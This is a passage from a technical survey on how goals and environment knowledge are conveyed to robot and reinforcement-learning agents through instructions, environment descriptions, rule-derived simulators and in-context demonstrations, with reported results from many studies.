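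General vision-language models can judge whether a robot is following an instruction, but not yet reliably. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had 22 models score progress in 2,831 robot episodes on a scale from 1 to 5, and none was accurate across all the tasks. Robot datasets contain few failures, so Lee and colleagues created some by pairing videos of successes with different instructions. This reverses hindsight experience replay by turning successes into failures. Two fairly small models trained on this data ranked first and fourth of the 22. On a real robot, training with the larger model's rewards worked better than training with those of a leading commercial model, but not as well as training with rewards from human judges. *TOPReward* (2026) skips the extra training and derives a progress score from the probabilities that a pretrained video model gives to its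 possible outputs. On one difficult task, weighting the training recordings by this score raised a robot arm's success from seven out of ten attempts to ten.

### What a sentence leaves out

The instruction "Take the parcel to the north-east room" doesn't specify where in the room to put the parcel, how carefully to carry it, which of two parcels to take or which door is open. Some of these omissions are harmless, because any answer will do or the robot can find out for itself. Others matter, and the robot can't find the answer by looking.

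*3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) separates doubts about which object the speaker means from doubts about what to do with it. "The cup on the left" may depend on where the speaker is standing, while "deal with the cup" could mean setting it upright, moving it or throwing it away. Route instructions can also be ambiguous. *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (2026) scored them on how clearly they indicated the way, and instructions for failed trips averaged 51.7, compared with 77.3 for successful trips. Instructions for failed trips were also vaguer about where to stop. The paper concludes that ambiguity directly makes failure more likely, but the difference could also arise because complicated routes are harder both to describe and to follow.

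Even an instruction that states the goal clearly usually leaves out how to achieve it. "Put the carrot on the plate" doesn't specify where to grasp the carrot or which path to take. A speaker can add these details, but a VLA may not have learned to use them. Park, Kim and colleagues point out in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) that robot datasets usually attach one sentence to a whole episode. The robot's movements change throughout the episode while the words stay the same, so the words may do little more than identify the task.

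### What people leave implicit

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured what people omit when nobody tells them how to phrase an instruction. Fifty students with no experience of robotics watched videos of a simulated robot arm doing 15 tasks. For each task, they wrote what they would say to another person who could help them do the same thing, which produced 750 instructions.

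Xu and Wu broke each task into manipulations, each with an action, an object and a destination. They checked which of these elements an instruction mentioned, and which it named directly instead of leaving the listener to work them out from the scene.

| Manipulations in the task | Average words | Elements mentioned | Elements named directly | Manipulations described separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
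| One | 9.1 | 95% | 89% | 100% |
| Two | 12.7 | 86% | 58% | 66% |
| Three or more | 15.8 | 74% | 27% | 21% |

Longer tasks got somewhat longer instructions, but people mostly summarised the extra steps. If there are three pieces of fruit, "Put all the fruit in the bowl" describes three manipulations as one. When no simple rule covered all the steps, 63% of instructions listed them one by one, compared with 12% when a rule such as sorting by colour applied. For tasks with an obvious purpose, such as clearing a table, 55% of instructions gave the purpose, and the listener had to work out the steps.

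### Which omissions robots can recover from

Xu and Wu next tested three robot policies on 120 simulated tasks, varying the instruction while keeping the task the same. The table gives results for the best policy, a VLA called π0.5. The last two rows cover only tasks with several manipulations, where π0.5 succeeded 23.5% of the time with a complete instruction.

| What the policy must work out | Example | Success | Loss in percentage points |
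|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Pick up the banana and place it in the bowl" | 38.0% | – |
| Which thing a description refers to | "Put the banana in the bowl on the left" | 35.2% | 2.8 |
| The action | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 33.5% | 4.5 |
| Things the instruction doesn't name | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" | 26.9% | 11.1 |
| The goal | "I need room on this table" | 22.8% | 15.2 |
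| The steps, from a grouped list | "Put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" | 15.9% | 7.6 |
| The steps, from a general description | "Put all the fruit in the bowl" | 13.1% | 10.4 |

π0.5 coped fairly well when it could find the answer in the scene, and badly when it had to infer the goal or split a summary into steps. The other two policies showed the same pattern. Across all three, each manipulation that an instruction failed to separate cost 4.4 to 5.2 percentage points, and each missing action, object or destination cost 3.6 to 4.8. An element that the policy only had to identify from the scene cost 1.0 to 1.6.

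These losses have two causes. Sometimes the instruction omits information the robot needs. If someone asks a robot to put a mug away and doesn't say where, even an ideal robot can only guess or ask. In other cases, the policy fails to work out what the instruction implies. "Put all the fruit in the bowl" is enough for a capable robot, because the camera shows which objects are fruit, so a better policy could eliminate this kind of loss without people changing how they speak. However, people summarise most on long tasks, where the policies depended most on having each step spelled out.

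Wording explains only part of the failure rate, since π0.5 failed 62% of the time even with complete instructions. On tasks with several steps, all three policies did better when they received one command at a time. The success rate of π0-FAST, another VLA, rose from 8.2% to 19.5%, although the commands contained no new information. Returning the arm to its starting position between commands raised π0.5's success rate by a further 11.8 percentage points. However, the simulator determined when each step was complete and the next command was due. In a kitchen, a person or another program would have to make that judgment.

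The students were also addressing an imagined person, and they might have been more explicit with a robot. The policies were tested on instructions that a language model wrote in the same styles, rather than on the students' sentences. The substitution probably made little difference, because 20 other people could pick out the human-written instruction only 52.8% of the time.

An agent can also learn to fill in the steps an instruction leaves out. For *Ask Your Humans*, Chen, Gupta and Marino (2020) collected 5,601 games in which people crafted items in a small grid world, typing each step before carrying it out. Their agent learned to write its own next step and then act on it. At test time it received only an item's name. On 35 items it had never made, it did better on average than agents trained without language. *Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning*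 (2026) leaves the robot's motor skills unchanged and uses reinforcement learning to choose the prompts given to its vision-language-action model (VLA).

### Amounts and positions in words

A speaker can make an instruction more precise by adding numbers, but the policy then has to connect small changes in wording to small changes in movement. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Text-to-3D Policy* with instructions that specified, for example, how far to open a drawer or where to move the gripper. For each task, a robot learned from 20 demonstrations, each with a different amount or position, and then had to carry out 20 instructions with new values.

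In a preliminary test, an ordinary policy learned little from the words. When the robot could see a marker at the target, it succeeded 55.0% of the time without an instruction and 54.7% with one. With the instruction but no marker, it succeeded 12.7% of the time. This fits the finding in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) that vision-language-action models rely on the prompt mainly when the scene doesn't reveal the task.

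Part of the problem is that a standard language encoder may give two sentences similar representations even when they call for different movements. The Text-to-3D Policy retrains the encoder in three stages:

1. A network learns to summarise recorded movements. To make the summary reflect the exact target, the network has to use it to predict rewards elsewhere in recordings with the same target.
2. The language encoder learns to match each sentence with its recording. It compares the sentence with the recording as a whole, and also compares individual words with individual moments, so that a changed number isn't lost in an otherwise identical sentence.
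3. A policy learns to copy the demonstrations, using the new sentence representation and a 3D view of the scene without any marker.

The robot doesn't need a demonstration or a reward for a new target. The table shows average success on unseen values in three sets of simulated tasks.

| Tasks | No instruction | Matching whole sentences | Matching words as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 16.2% | 36.1% | 50.3% |
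| ManiSkill | 20.4% | 40.7% | 54.2% |
| RoboTwin | 7.2% | 30.8% | 41.8% |

These tests were strict; in Meta-World, for example, a pushed object had to end up within 1 cm of the right position. When a real arm had to place a pill bottle or a stapler within 3 cm of a target, matching words as well raised its success rate from 47.5% to 65.0%.

More demonstrations helped more than the better encoder. With 40 training values instead of 20, success in Meta-World rose from 50.3% to 76.4%, while the simpler method, which matches only whole sentences, reached 69.2%. When a single policy had to learn all five Meta-World tasks, the average advantage of matching words shrank to about 5 points. But the simpler method was about 10 points better at picking up and placing an object and 1 point better at reaching a target.

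Yang and colleagues didn't compare their method with a policy that receives the same targets as plain numbers, as Deisenroth and colleagues' robots do. Their experiments therefore don't show how much precision the robot loses by getting its coordinates in a sentence. Yang and colleagues argue that language is still worth using because it can express goals that a fixed set of numbers can't. But their instructions came from fixed templates, with the same wording in training and testing, so it's unclear how the robot would respond to "a bit further to the left".

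## Can text describe the environment as well as the goal?

The delivery robot can interpret "take the parcel to the north-east room" correctly and still run into a closed door. Adding "only the right door is open" would help it avoid the detour. This extra sentence is an *environment description*, meaning text or code about how the environment works. Unlike an instruction, it doesn't tell the robot to do anything.

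*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli et al., 2019) distinguishes instructive text from descriptive text. In a game with scorpions, "avoid the scorpion" is an instruction and "scorpions are fast" is a description. The survey also separates *language-conditional* problems, where the text is part of the task, from *language-assisted* ones, where it only makes learning easier. A description can belong to either kind. If scorpions are fast in every episode, the agent will learn this during training anyway, so the description only speeds up learning. If their speed changes between episodes, the description is part of the task specification.

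Descriptive text is plentiful, because manuals, wikis and books are full of it. Yet Luketina and colleagues found only a handful of studies that used it. The agent has to find the passage that matters and then connect it to what it observes. Descriptions also differ widely in coverage:

| Kind of text | Example for the delivery robot | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | "The right door is open" | The room, the rewards and the rest of the building |
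| Strategy manual | "Staff usually leave the right door open, so try it first" | Which door is open today, and the room |
| Description of dynamics | The layout, which door is open and what happens when the robot pushes a closed one | The room and the rewards |
| Complete rulebook | All the dynamics, the right room, the reward of 10 and the cost of 1 per step | Nothing |

### A strategy manual

In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014), Branavan, Silver and Barzilay gave an agent the 2,083-sentence official manual for Civilization II, the strategy game it was playing. At each step the agent simulated 500 continuations on separate copies of the game, using the manual to help estimate which actions were promising. Nobody marked the useful sentences. Luketina and colleagues explain that the agent learned to pick them out only by reducing the error in its value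 estimates. Hand-made features helped, such as one that matched the action "irrigate" with the word "irrigate".

The agent didn't depend on the manual for the rules, because the copies of the game supplied the dynamics. Soemers and colleagues add that the manual doesn't fully describe the game, and that the experiment didn't test whether reading helps in unseen environments.

### Monsters and weapons

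An agent does not need to read facts that never change, so *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduces a game, Read to Fight Monsters, whose facts change in every episode. The agent moves around a small grid with two monsters and two items. It receives a goal, such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest", and a document that lists the members of each team and the weapons that beat each type of monster.

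Suppose the grid contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. The agent has to combine the document with what it sees:

1. The document lists goblins, jaguars and lynxes as members of the Order of the Forest.
2. Only the goblin is on the grid, and it is a fire monster.
3. According to the document, fanatical and shimmering weapons beat fire monsters.
4. The sword is fanatical, so the agent should pick it up and then fight the goblin.

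The agent earns 1 for winning and −1 for losing, and it loses if it fights with the wrong weapon or attacks the bat. In the next episode, goblins may belong to another team and fire monsters may be weak against arcane weapons, so remembering the last episode doesn't help. There are more than 2 million possible environments, and no assignment of monsters, teams and weapons appears in both training and testing. The document covers only what varies between episodes, so it leaves out that monsters tend to chase the player, which is always true and can be learned in training.

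In the earlier method of Bahdanau and colleagues, a sentence adjusts how the network processes an image. Zhong and colleagues also let what the agent sees adjust how the network processes the text. The table gives win rates in the simplest version of the game, where monsters stand still and each weapon type beats one type of monster.

| Agent | Training | New dynamics | New dynamics, larger grid |
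|---|---|---|---|
| Text joined to the image | 24% | 25% | 13% |
| Text adjusts the image | 49% | 49% | 32% |
| Each adjusts the other | 84% | 83% | 66% |

An agent that guessed both the item and the monster would win about 25% of the time. Simplified versions of the best agent won about half their games, typically by attacking the right monster with a random item. The full agent did almost exactly as well with new dynamics as with familiar ones, so it must have been using the document.

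The full game is much harder, with moving monsters, several possible matches for each fact and sentences built from human-written templates. An agent that started on this version won 23% of its training games. An agent that worked up to it in stages won 65% of its training games and 55% of games with new dynamics, while people win consistently.

### Text that makes an agent worse

Cao, Wang and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Compositional Policy Learning via Language Grounding*, found that an agent can use descriptions well in training and then be misled by them. Their platform, BabyAI++, adds coloured floor tiles to a grid world. A tile may be a trap that ends the episode, a sticky patch that takes three actions to leave, or a spot where the left and right controls are swapped. The colours change meaning between episodes, and sentences such as "green tiles are sticky" give their current meanings.

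Some pairs never occur in training. For example, an agent may have met green tiles and traps but never a green trap. The tests include all pairs. This table shows how often agents trained by reinforcement learning succeeded at two tasks.

| Agent | Pick up an object: training | Test | Reach a ball on a larger map: training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 92.1% | 86.3% | 49.9% | 48.8% |
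| Text joined to the image | 92.0% | 88.0% | 57.5% | 54.1% |
| Text adjusts the image | 94.4% | 70.1% | 70.7% | 58.6% |
| Each sentence matched to tiles | 94.9% | 91.9% | 84.6% | 74.3% |

On the first task, the agent whose text adjusted the image beat the agent without text in training, but did 16 points worse in the test. It had probably learned how to respond to particular pairs of colour and effect, not what each word meant. The most successful design matches each position on the grid to the sentence that applies there, so it can handle a familiar effect on a colour that never had it before. Because the tests also include familiar pairs, the drop on new pairs alone is probably larger than the table shows.

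### Rules complete enough to run

The document in Read to Fight Monsters doesn't contain enough information to rebuild the environment. Soemers and colleagues propose using descriptions that do. A user describes the environment, a compiler turns the description into a simulator, and the agent receives the same description as an input. The user then doesn't need an engineer to program the environment, and the agent can read how it works instead of guessing.

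The description could be in a *domain-specific language*, a formal language designed for one family of problems. Examples are the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) for planning problems and Ludii for games. Ludii's library has more than 1,400 games, some contributed by designers with little or no programming experience. Somebody still has to build the compiler, so the approach is worthwhile only if many environments share one language.

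Plain language would be even easier for users. Soemers and colleagues describe Tic-Tac-Toe in four sentences. Two players take turns drawing a circle or a cross in an empty cell of a 3-by-3 grid. A player wins by completing a straight or diagonal line of three, and the game is a draw if the board fills up first. The Ludii version omits the turn-taking and the draw because the compiler assumes both by default. A complete description can therefore be short if its reader already knows the conventions.

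Soemers and colleagues argue that complete descriptions are probably necessary for unrestricted zero-shot generalisation, citing the principle of unchanged optimality. In their comparison, a newcomer to a video game can guess, perhaps wrongly, that something resembling fire is dangerous, whereas a newcomer to a board game can't play well until somebody explains the rules, but may then play well immediately.

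The argument depends on the word "unrestricted". Many agents don't need a full description because they can see what they need or discover it in time, as Procgen agents do. But an agent that has to handle anything the language can express will sometimes need to know a hidden fact before it can discover it. With complete descriptions, the agent could also practise by writing new ones, compiling them and training in the resulting environments. This would help because even 1,059 existing board games leave large gaps in the range of possible games.

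### Ambiguity, actions and physics

People who write rules leave things out. Soemers and colleagues suggest that, for now, a language model could translate plain text into a domain-specific language, and the user could correct the translation before compiling it.

*GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of 50 generated games, shows how such gaps can be found. A second language model rebuilt each game from its rulebook alone, and comparing the two versions revealed 82 possible discrepancies. This comparison and other checks uncovered one bug in the games' code and some problems in the rulebooks' wording, mostly missing details. The corrected rulebooks then passed all of more than 220,000 automatic checks.

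A description may also not list the available actions. Most RL networks have one output per action, so the designer needs the full list in advance. In the board game Hex, the Ludii rule for moving amounts to "add a piece to any empty cell". A person who knows the size of the board can see that there is one action per cell, but software has no general way to infer this from Ludii's hundreds of keywords. Researchers have ended up with networks in which several different moves share one output. Software can infer the actions from descriptions in the logic-based Stanford Game Description Language, but these are longer and harder to write. A planner can avoid the problem by getting the legal moves for the current state from the simulator.

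The physical world is harder still to describe, because nobody can write down the exact friction of a floor or the stiffness of a towel. Soemers and colleagues make an exception for robots that train in the real world, because the hardware and the laws of physics already determine the actions and dynamics. The user needs to describe only the goal or reward. This removes the need to program a simulator, but the delivery robot still has to find out missing facts, such as which door is open.

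### Turning rules into a simulator

Language models can now write simulators from rules. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in plain language and records of five games between players who moved at random. The model wrote a Python program, the *code world model*, that lists the legal moves in each position and computes the result of each move. Automatic tests compared the program with the records, and the model corrected any errors. A standard planning algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, then ran 1,000 simulations in the program before each move.

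The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly, given the same rules and records. The table covers the seven games that end in a win, loss or draw, with 200 matches per game. The first three games are well known, and the researchers created the other four for the study.

| Game | Simulator accuracy | Wins | Losses | Wins by forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 99.9% | 200 | 0 | 200 |
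| Connect Four | 100% | 200 | 0 | 3 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 100% | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised Tic-Tac-Toe | 100% | 182 | 17 | 0 |
| Generalised chess | 100% | 200 | 0 | 189 |
| Quadranto | 100% | 166 | 26 | 16 |
| Hand of War | 98.1% | 68 | 118 | 16 |

Both players had the same information, so the planner's advantage came from turning that information into a program and planning with it. In Connect Four and generalised Tic-Tac-Toe, the planner won by playing better. In backgammon and generalised chess, it won almost entirely because its opponent forfeited, which usually indicates an illegal move. Those results show that the program followed the rules more reliably, but they give little evidence about which player had the better strategy.

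The method failed on gin rummy, which has an intricate scoring procedure. The simulator still failed more than a fifth of the test checks after 500 attempts to correct it. The agent forfeited 94% of its matches against a planner that had the game's real code.

The five recorded games come from the test environment, so this isn't zero-shot policy transfer as Kirk and colleagues define it. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) check simulators without recorded games. A leading language model reads the rules and writes roughly five short scenarios per game, which the simulator has to reproduce. Training with these checks made a small, 3-billion-parameter model better at following the rules, although games with hidden information remained difficult.

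The rules can come from text written for other purposes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) turned Wikipedia descriptions into 360 playable environments, including Achi, a board game from Ghana.

### One missing rule

A simulator can pass every test and still lack a rule that matters in competent play. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied a small war game with a tiebreak based on the players' remaining material. The tiebreak decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A simulator without this rule predicted every move in the sampled random games correctly. Counting a draw as half a win, a planner that used this simulator scored only 0.404 per game against a planner with the true rules, compared with about 0.495 when both planners had the true rules.

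The expected damage from a missing rule that the tests fail to reveal is

damage = loss in play × (1 − p)^N

where p is the probability that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of games in the test. With p = 2.5%, five random games would all miss the tiebreak 88% of the time, and 100 games would miss it 8% of the time.

When a rule was missing from the rulebook, models from the GPT-5 family didn't infer it from additional examples, even when Aguilar Martín chose examples that showed the rule at work. The models translated only the rules they had been given. Adding the missing sentence to the rulebook was more effective than adding data.

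Testing moves also can't reveal errors about what each player can see. In a version of Tic-Tac-Toe with hidden information, a model that hadn't received the rule about hidden information wrote a simulator that predicted every move correctly but got the players' observations right only 2% of the time.

### A robot that works from documentation

For a physical robot, text can describe the controls and the agent can measure the rest. Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation*, tested this with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without training it for the tasks or the robot. The agent receives two documents:

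- The *task definition* gives the goal, the constraints, the criteria for success and any reference images or videos.
- The *interface documentation* explains how to request camera images, read the robot's state, and move the arm and gripper.

Neither document gives the objects' positions. The agent requests images, writes programs to calculate where things are, moves the arm and checks the result. In one run, a tube fell over when the gripper released it. The agent tilted its next grasp by 15 degrees, set the tube upright and checked that it was stable.

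| Task | Main form of the goal | Successes | Average time | Average model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assemble four pairs of parts | Video | 8 of 10 | 37.2 min | $16.62 |
| Build a pyramid | Image | 10 of 10 | 21.6 min | $11.69 |
| Build two towers | Image | 10 of 10 | 20.6 min | $9.92 |
| Build a six-block tower | Image | 9 of 10 | 28.2 min | $14.93 |
| Turn six dice to a given number | Words | 10 of 10 | 37.9 min | $21.07 |
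| Throw an object at a target | Words | 9 of 10 | 11.1 min | $8.24 |
| Fold a towel, one end at a time | Video | 5 of 5 | 50.8 min | $24.14 |
| Fold a towel, both ends together | Video | 3 of 5 | 21.4 min | $7.46 |

The times and costs are averages over successful attempts. A faster version, which groups routine actions, assembled the four pairs in 7.6 minutes for $3.82 and succeeded in all five attempts.

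Jia and colleagues also tested ASPIRE, a system that prepares a fixed program in a simulator, refines it on the real robot and then runs it unchanged. Its pyramid program succeeded in all 25 simulated trials but in only one of ten real ones. The agent that kept observing and revising its actions succeeded in all ten real trials. So a simulator good enough for preparing a program can still be a poor substitute for checking what happens in the real world.

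Six of the eight tasks used a video or image to convey the goal, so these results don't show that text alone is enough. The assembly task also came with a written guide to the video. But the dice and throwing tasks show that a goal in words, combined with documentation and cameras, can be enough for some demanding physical tasks.

The same documents were much less useful to weaker models. On a simpler assembly task with two pairs of parts, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all five attempts, GPT-5.6 Terra in one and GPT-5.6 Luna in none.

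## What can an agent read off an expert demonstration?

Some tasks are easier to perform than to describe. Jia and colleagues, for example, used a video to show their agent how to fold a towel. A demonstration usually contains the states the expert passed through and the action they took in each one. An agent can train on demonstrations, which changes its weights, or take one as an input, as it would a coordinate or a sentence. Researchers call a demonstration used as an input an *in-context demonstration*, where "context" means the model's input.

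### From recording to action

The agent is usually a transformer, which predicts the next item in a sequence. Its input starts with the expert's recording and continues with the agent's own episode so far:

s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T, then the agent's own states and actions, ending with its current state

The network outputs a probability for each possible action. The agent takes one of these actions, the environment produces a new state, and both are added to the end of the sequence. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The sequence preserves the order of events, unlike the task vectors of Tirinzoni and colleagues.

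To train the network, a designer collects recordings from many tasks and places one or more recordings of a task before another recording of the same task. The network learns to predict the expert's actions, with a loss of −log p for each action, where p is the probability it gave to the action the expert took. An earlier recording improves these predictions only if it contains useful information that the later states don't show, such as which of several similar tasks the expert was doing.

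Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, used demonstrations to tell tasks apart. Their agent, Gato, was a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that played Atari games, captioned images and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Some of its tasks had the same controls and the same kind of observations, so these weren't always enough to identify the task. Reed and colleagues therefore added a prompt from another episode of the same task to a quarter of the training sequences, instead of numbering the tasks. Half of these prompts came from the end of the episode, which often showed the goal, and half from anywhere in it.

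In tests, Gato's prompt was the beginning of a successful demonstration. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks, but it had trained on all 604. It could take in only 1,024 tokens (units of data) at a time, whereas a simulated block-stacking episode averaged about 63,000. A prompt therefore covered less than 2% of such an episode, which might be enough for Gato to identify a familiar task but not to work out what a new one requires.

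For new tasks, Reed and colleagues retrained the network instead. All of Gato's stacking data showed a red block going onto a blue one. To teach it to put a blue block on a green one, they recorded 500 demonstrations on the real robot in 2 hours and 45 minutes and added some simulated ones. The retrained Gato succeeded 60% of the time.

### Inferring the task from past experience

An agent can also learn from a recording of non-expert behavior if the recording includes rewards. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a *Decision-Pretrained Transformer*. It receives recorded steps from an unknown task, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state, along with a separate state for which it learns to predict the best action. The target actions in training come from an optimal policy, or from an ordinary RL agent,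 which lowers performance only slightly.

One test was Dark Room, a 10-by-10 grid where the agent earns 1 per step while it stands on a hidden goal. Lee and colleagues trained the transformer on 80 goal positions and tested it on the other 20. Given an expert's recording, the transformer was nearly optimal. Given a recording of random movement that had earned only 1.1 on average, it earned 61.5. If the random walk had reached the goal, the agent went straight there. An expert's recording can show where the goal is even without rewards, because the expert goes there and stays, but a random recording can show it only through the reward.

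In a version of the room with three possible tasks, the transformer also combined demonstrations of two tasks to find a route for the third, which had not appeared in training.

Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this kind of training produces *posterior sampling*, an established method for acting under uncertainty. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) summarises it in three steps:

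1. Use the recorded data to update the probability of each possible task.
2. Draw one task at random from these probabilities.
3. Follow the best policy for that task.

Suppose that, given the recording, there is a 70% chance that the best action for the task is "left". The prediction with the lowest average loss then gives "left" a probability of 70%. An agent that samples its action from this prediction behaves as if it had drawn a task and followed the best policy for it, although the network doesn't carry out these steps explicitly.

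Posterior sampling works well over many attempts, because each failure rules something out, but it can be a poor choice when the agent has only one attempt. Suppose the delivery robot's recording stops just after a courier has gone through the right door, so the robot knows the door but not the room. Posterior sampling would pick one of the four rooms at random and go there, although the expected return of doing so is −1.5 and the robot would do better to stay put.

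The proof assumes that the network has fitted its training data perfectly and that whoever produced the recorded actions knew no more about the task than the recording shows. The second assumption rules out most expert demonstrations. For example, a courier who turns right because he knows that the right door is open is using knowledge that may not be in the recording. When Lee and colleagues trained a second model on data with many expert actions, it learned a different strategy and became less likely to choose actions that appeared only rarely in the recording. This makes sense because an expert's choice is itself evidence about which action is best.

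### Learning a new game from a few recordings

Raparthy and colleagues trained their transformer on 10,000 levels of each of 12 Procgen games and tested it on four unfamiliar ones. They also tried it on MiniHack, a collection of dungeon tasks. There they trained it on recordings from 12 tasks, with about 100,000 levels in total, and tested it on tasks it had never seen. People recorded the demonstrations for most of the new tasks by hand.

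How well a transformer used a demonstration depended on how its training data was arranged. Raparthy and colleagues trained two transformers on a task with six connected rooms, then gave each a single demonstration of an unfamiliar labyrinth, where reaching the goal earns 1. The transformer trained on one recording at a time scored −0.323, while the one trained on several at a time scored 0.780 because it had learned to use one recording to predict another.

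Each demonstration came from the same level as the test, so an agent could replay it if the game were predictable. Raparthy and colleagues made replaying harder by giving Procgen a 20% chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A route with 20 changes of action would then go exactly as recorded only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01).

The transformer did better on the new MiniHack tasks than a lookup table that copies the expert's action whenever the agent reaches a recorded state. The table was competitive in only one of the new Procgen games, Plunder. The transformer's scores rose as it received more demonstrations. On games from its training set, demonstrations made little difference, presumably because it had already learned to play them.

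Raparthy and colleagues measured how often the agent copied the expert's action in states that appeared in the demonstration, to find out why it did much better on some new MiniHack tasks than on others.

| What happened | Copied the expert | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent used the demonstration | Often | High | A labyrinth |
| The agent relied on its training | Seldom | High | A larger version of a training maze |
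| A few mistakes ruined the attempt | Often | Low | A corridor with a four-way fork and traps |
| Neither the demonstration nor the training helped | Seldom | Low | Crossing streams of lava |

An agent can copy the expert correctly in most states and still fail, because one slip may take it somewhere the recording doesn't cover. Training with unreliable controls improved performance even when the test controls were reliable. Under unreliable controls, recordings of the same level differed from one another, so the transformer couldn't learn just to copy them.

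### What a recording reveals and withholds

Suppose the delivery robot receives a recording of a courier who goes through the right door, walks to the north-east room and hands over the parcel. The robot can learn from the recording which door is open and which room the parcel should go to, but it can be more certain about the door. The courier could get through the door only if it was open, whereas the robot has to assume that the courier chose the correct room.

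If couriers choose correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other rooms, there is a 90% chance that the north-east room is correct. The expected return from following the recording is then 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5, compared with 6 if couriers never make mistakes. If the demonstrator is usually wrong, the expected return from following the recording could be negative.

| | What the recording reveals | What it withholds |
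|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | The effects of actions along the courier's route | What would happen anywhere else |
| Goal | Where the courier went and stopped | Which features of the trip mattered |
| Behaviour | One way to succeed | Whether there is a better way, and how to recover from a mistake |

The recording also doesn't show why the courier took each action. If the courier walks round one patch of floor, the patch may be wet today, a rule may forbid stepping on it, or the courier may just have a habit of going that way. The robot should copy the detour in only some of these cases, but the recording looks the same in all of them.

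A recording can also go out of date. Suppose that the room is the same as yesterday but the left door is now open instead of the right one. A robot that follows yesterday's recording goes to the right door, finds it closed and has to go round, so it earns 10 − 10 = 0. With only the room's coordinates, it would try a door at random and earn 3 on average. More generally, if q is the probability that the doors have changed since the recording, then

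expected return from following the recording = 6 − 6q

so following it beats having only the coordinates if q is less than 0.5. This calculation assumes that the robot turns back when it finds the door closed. A robot that only imitates might keep pushing, because the courier never had to turn back.

### When the expert knows more than the learner

An expert may act on facts that the learner can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two closed boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that, in those recordings, each box gets opened half the time and the opened box always contains the prize.

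But when the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the real chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if the expert had made it.

In a longer task, this can make an agent persist with a mistake. Another of their examples is a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm and pulls it 60% of the time, and pulls each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose that a model trained on the expert's recordings pulls arm 3 at random and wins nothing. Before the pull, the probability that arm 3 was the best was 0.2. Afterwards, it should be

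(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08

A model that treats the pull as the expert's choice includes the expert's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 as well:

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.33

The model has become more confident in arm 3 after the loss, when it should have become less confident. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while a loss is only three times as likely on a bad arm as on the best. So the false evidence from the pull outweighs the real evidence from the loss.

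Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 pulls in which the model made this error. In two of them, it settled on the wrong arm. In one, it pulled arm 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. In each of three runs without the error, at least eight of the last ten pulls were of the best arm.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) call this repetition *latching* in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, and note that other researchers had observed it in self-driving systems that kept repeating a steering or braking action. They tested a similar machine with five arms while varying how reliable the expert and the feedback were. An agent that learned only from recordings eventually matched the expert under some conditions, but under others it was still choosing no better than chance after 2,000 steps. A slight change in reliability could be enough to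 switch the result. The agent succeeded under a wider range of conditions when the expert made more mistakes, because each of the expert's actions was then weaker evidence about the best arm.

Giving the agent more memory can make latching worse. In one experiment, a simulated running robot had to reach a target speed that the expert could see. The learner could see only whether it was running too fast or too slowly. Giving the learner access to the last five steps lowered its score when it learned by copying recordings, even though the extra history should have helped it work out the target.

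The delivery robot could have the same trouble with its doors. Suppose that couriers read a notice that shows which door is open, but the robot's camera can't see it. In the training recordings, half of the couriers go left and half go right, and none reaches a closed door. The robot picks a side at random. Once it has walked left, its history looks the same as that of a courier who knew the left door was open, so it is unlikely to change course if it finds the door closed.

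### Letting the learner make its own mistakes

In principle, the agent can solve this by treating its own actions as *interventions*, which means learning from their effects but not from the fact that it chose them. The first of the two slot machine calculations works this way. But a network trained to continue an expert's recordings has learned to treat every earlier action as the expert's.

Ortega and colleagues propose a different way of training, which they call *counterfactual teaching*:

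1. The agent predicts what the expert would do, then chooses its own action from that prediction.
2. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals the ideal action for that situation.
3. The agent's loss depends on the probability it gave to the ideal action, but the episode continues from the action it actually took.

The agent therefore practises with histories that contain its own mistakes and learns what the expert would do next. DAgger, an older method, trains agents in much the same way. It was originally designed to teach agents what to do in states that experts rarely visit.

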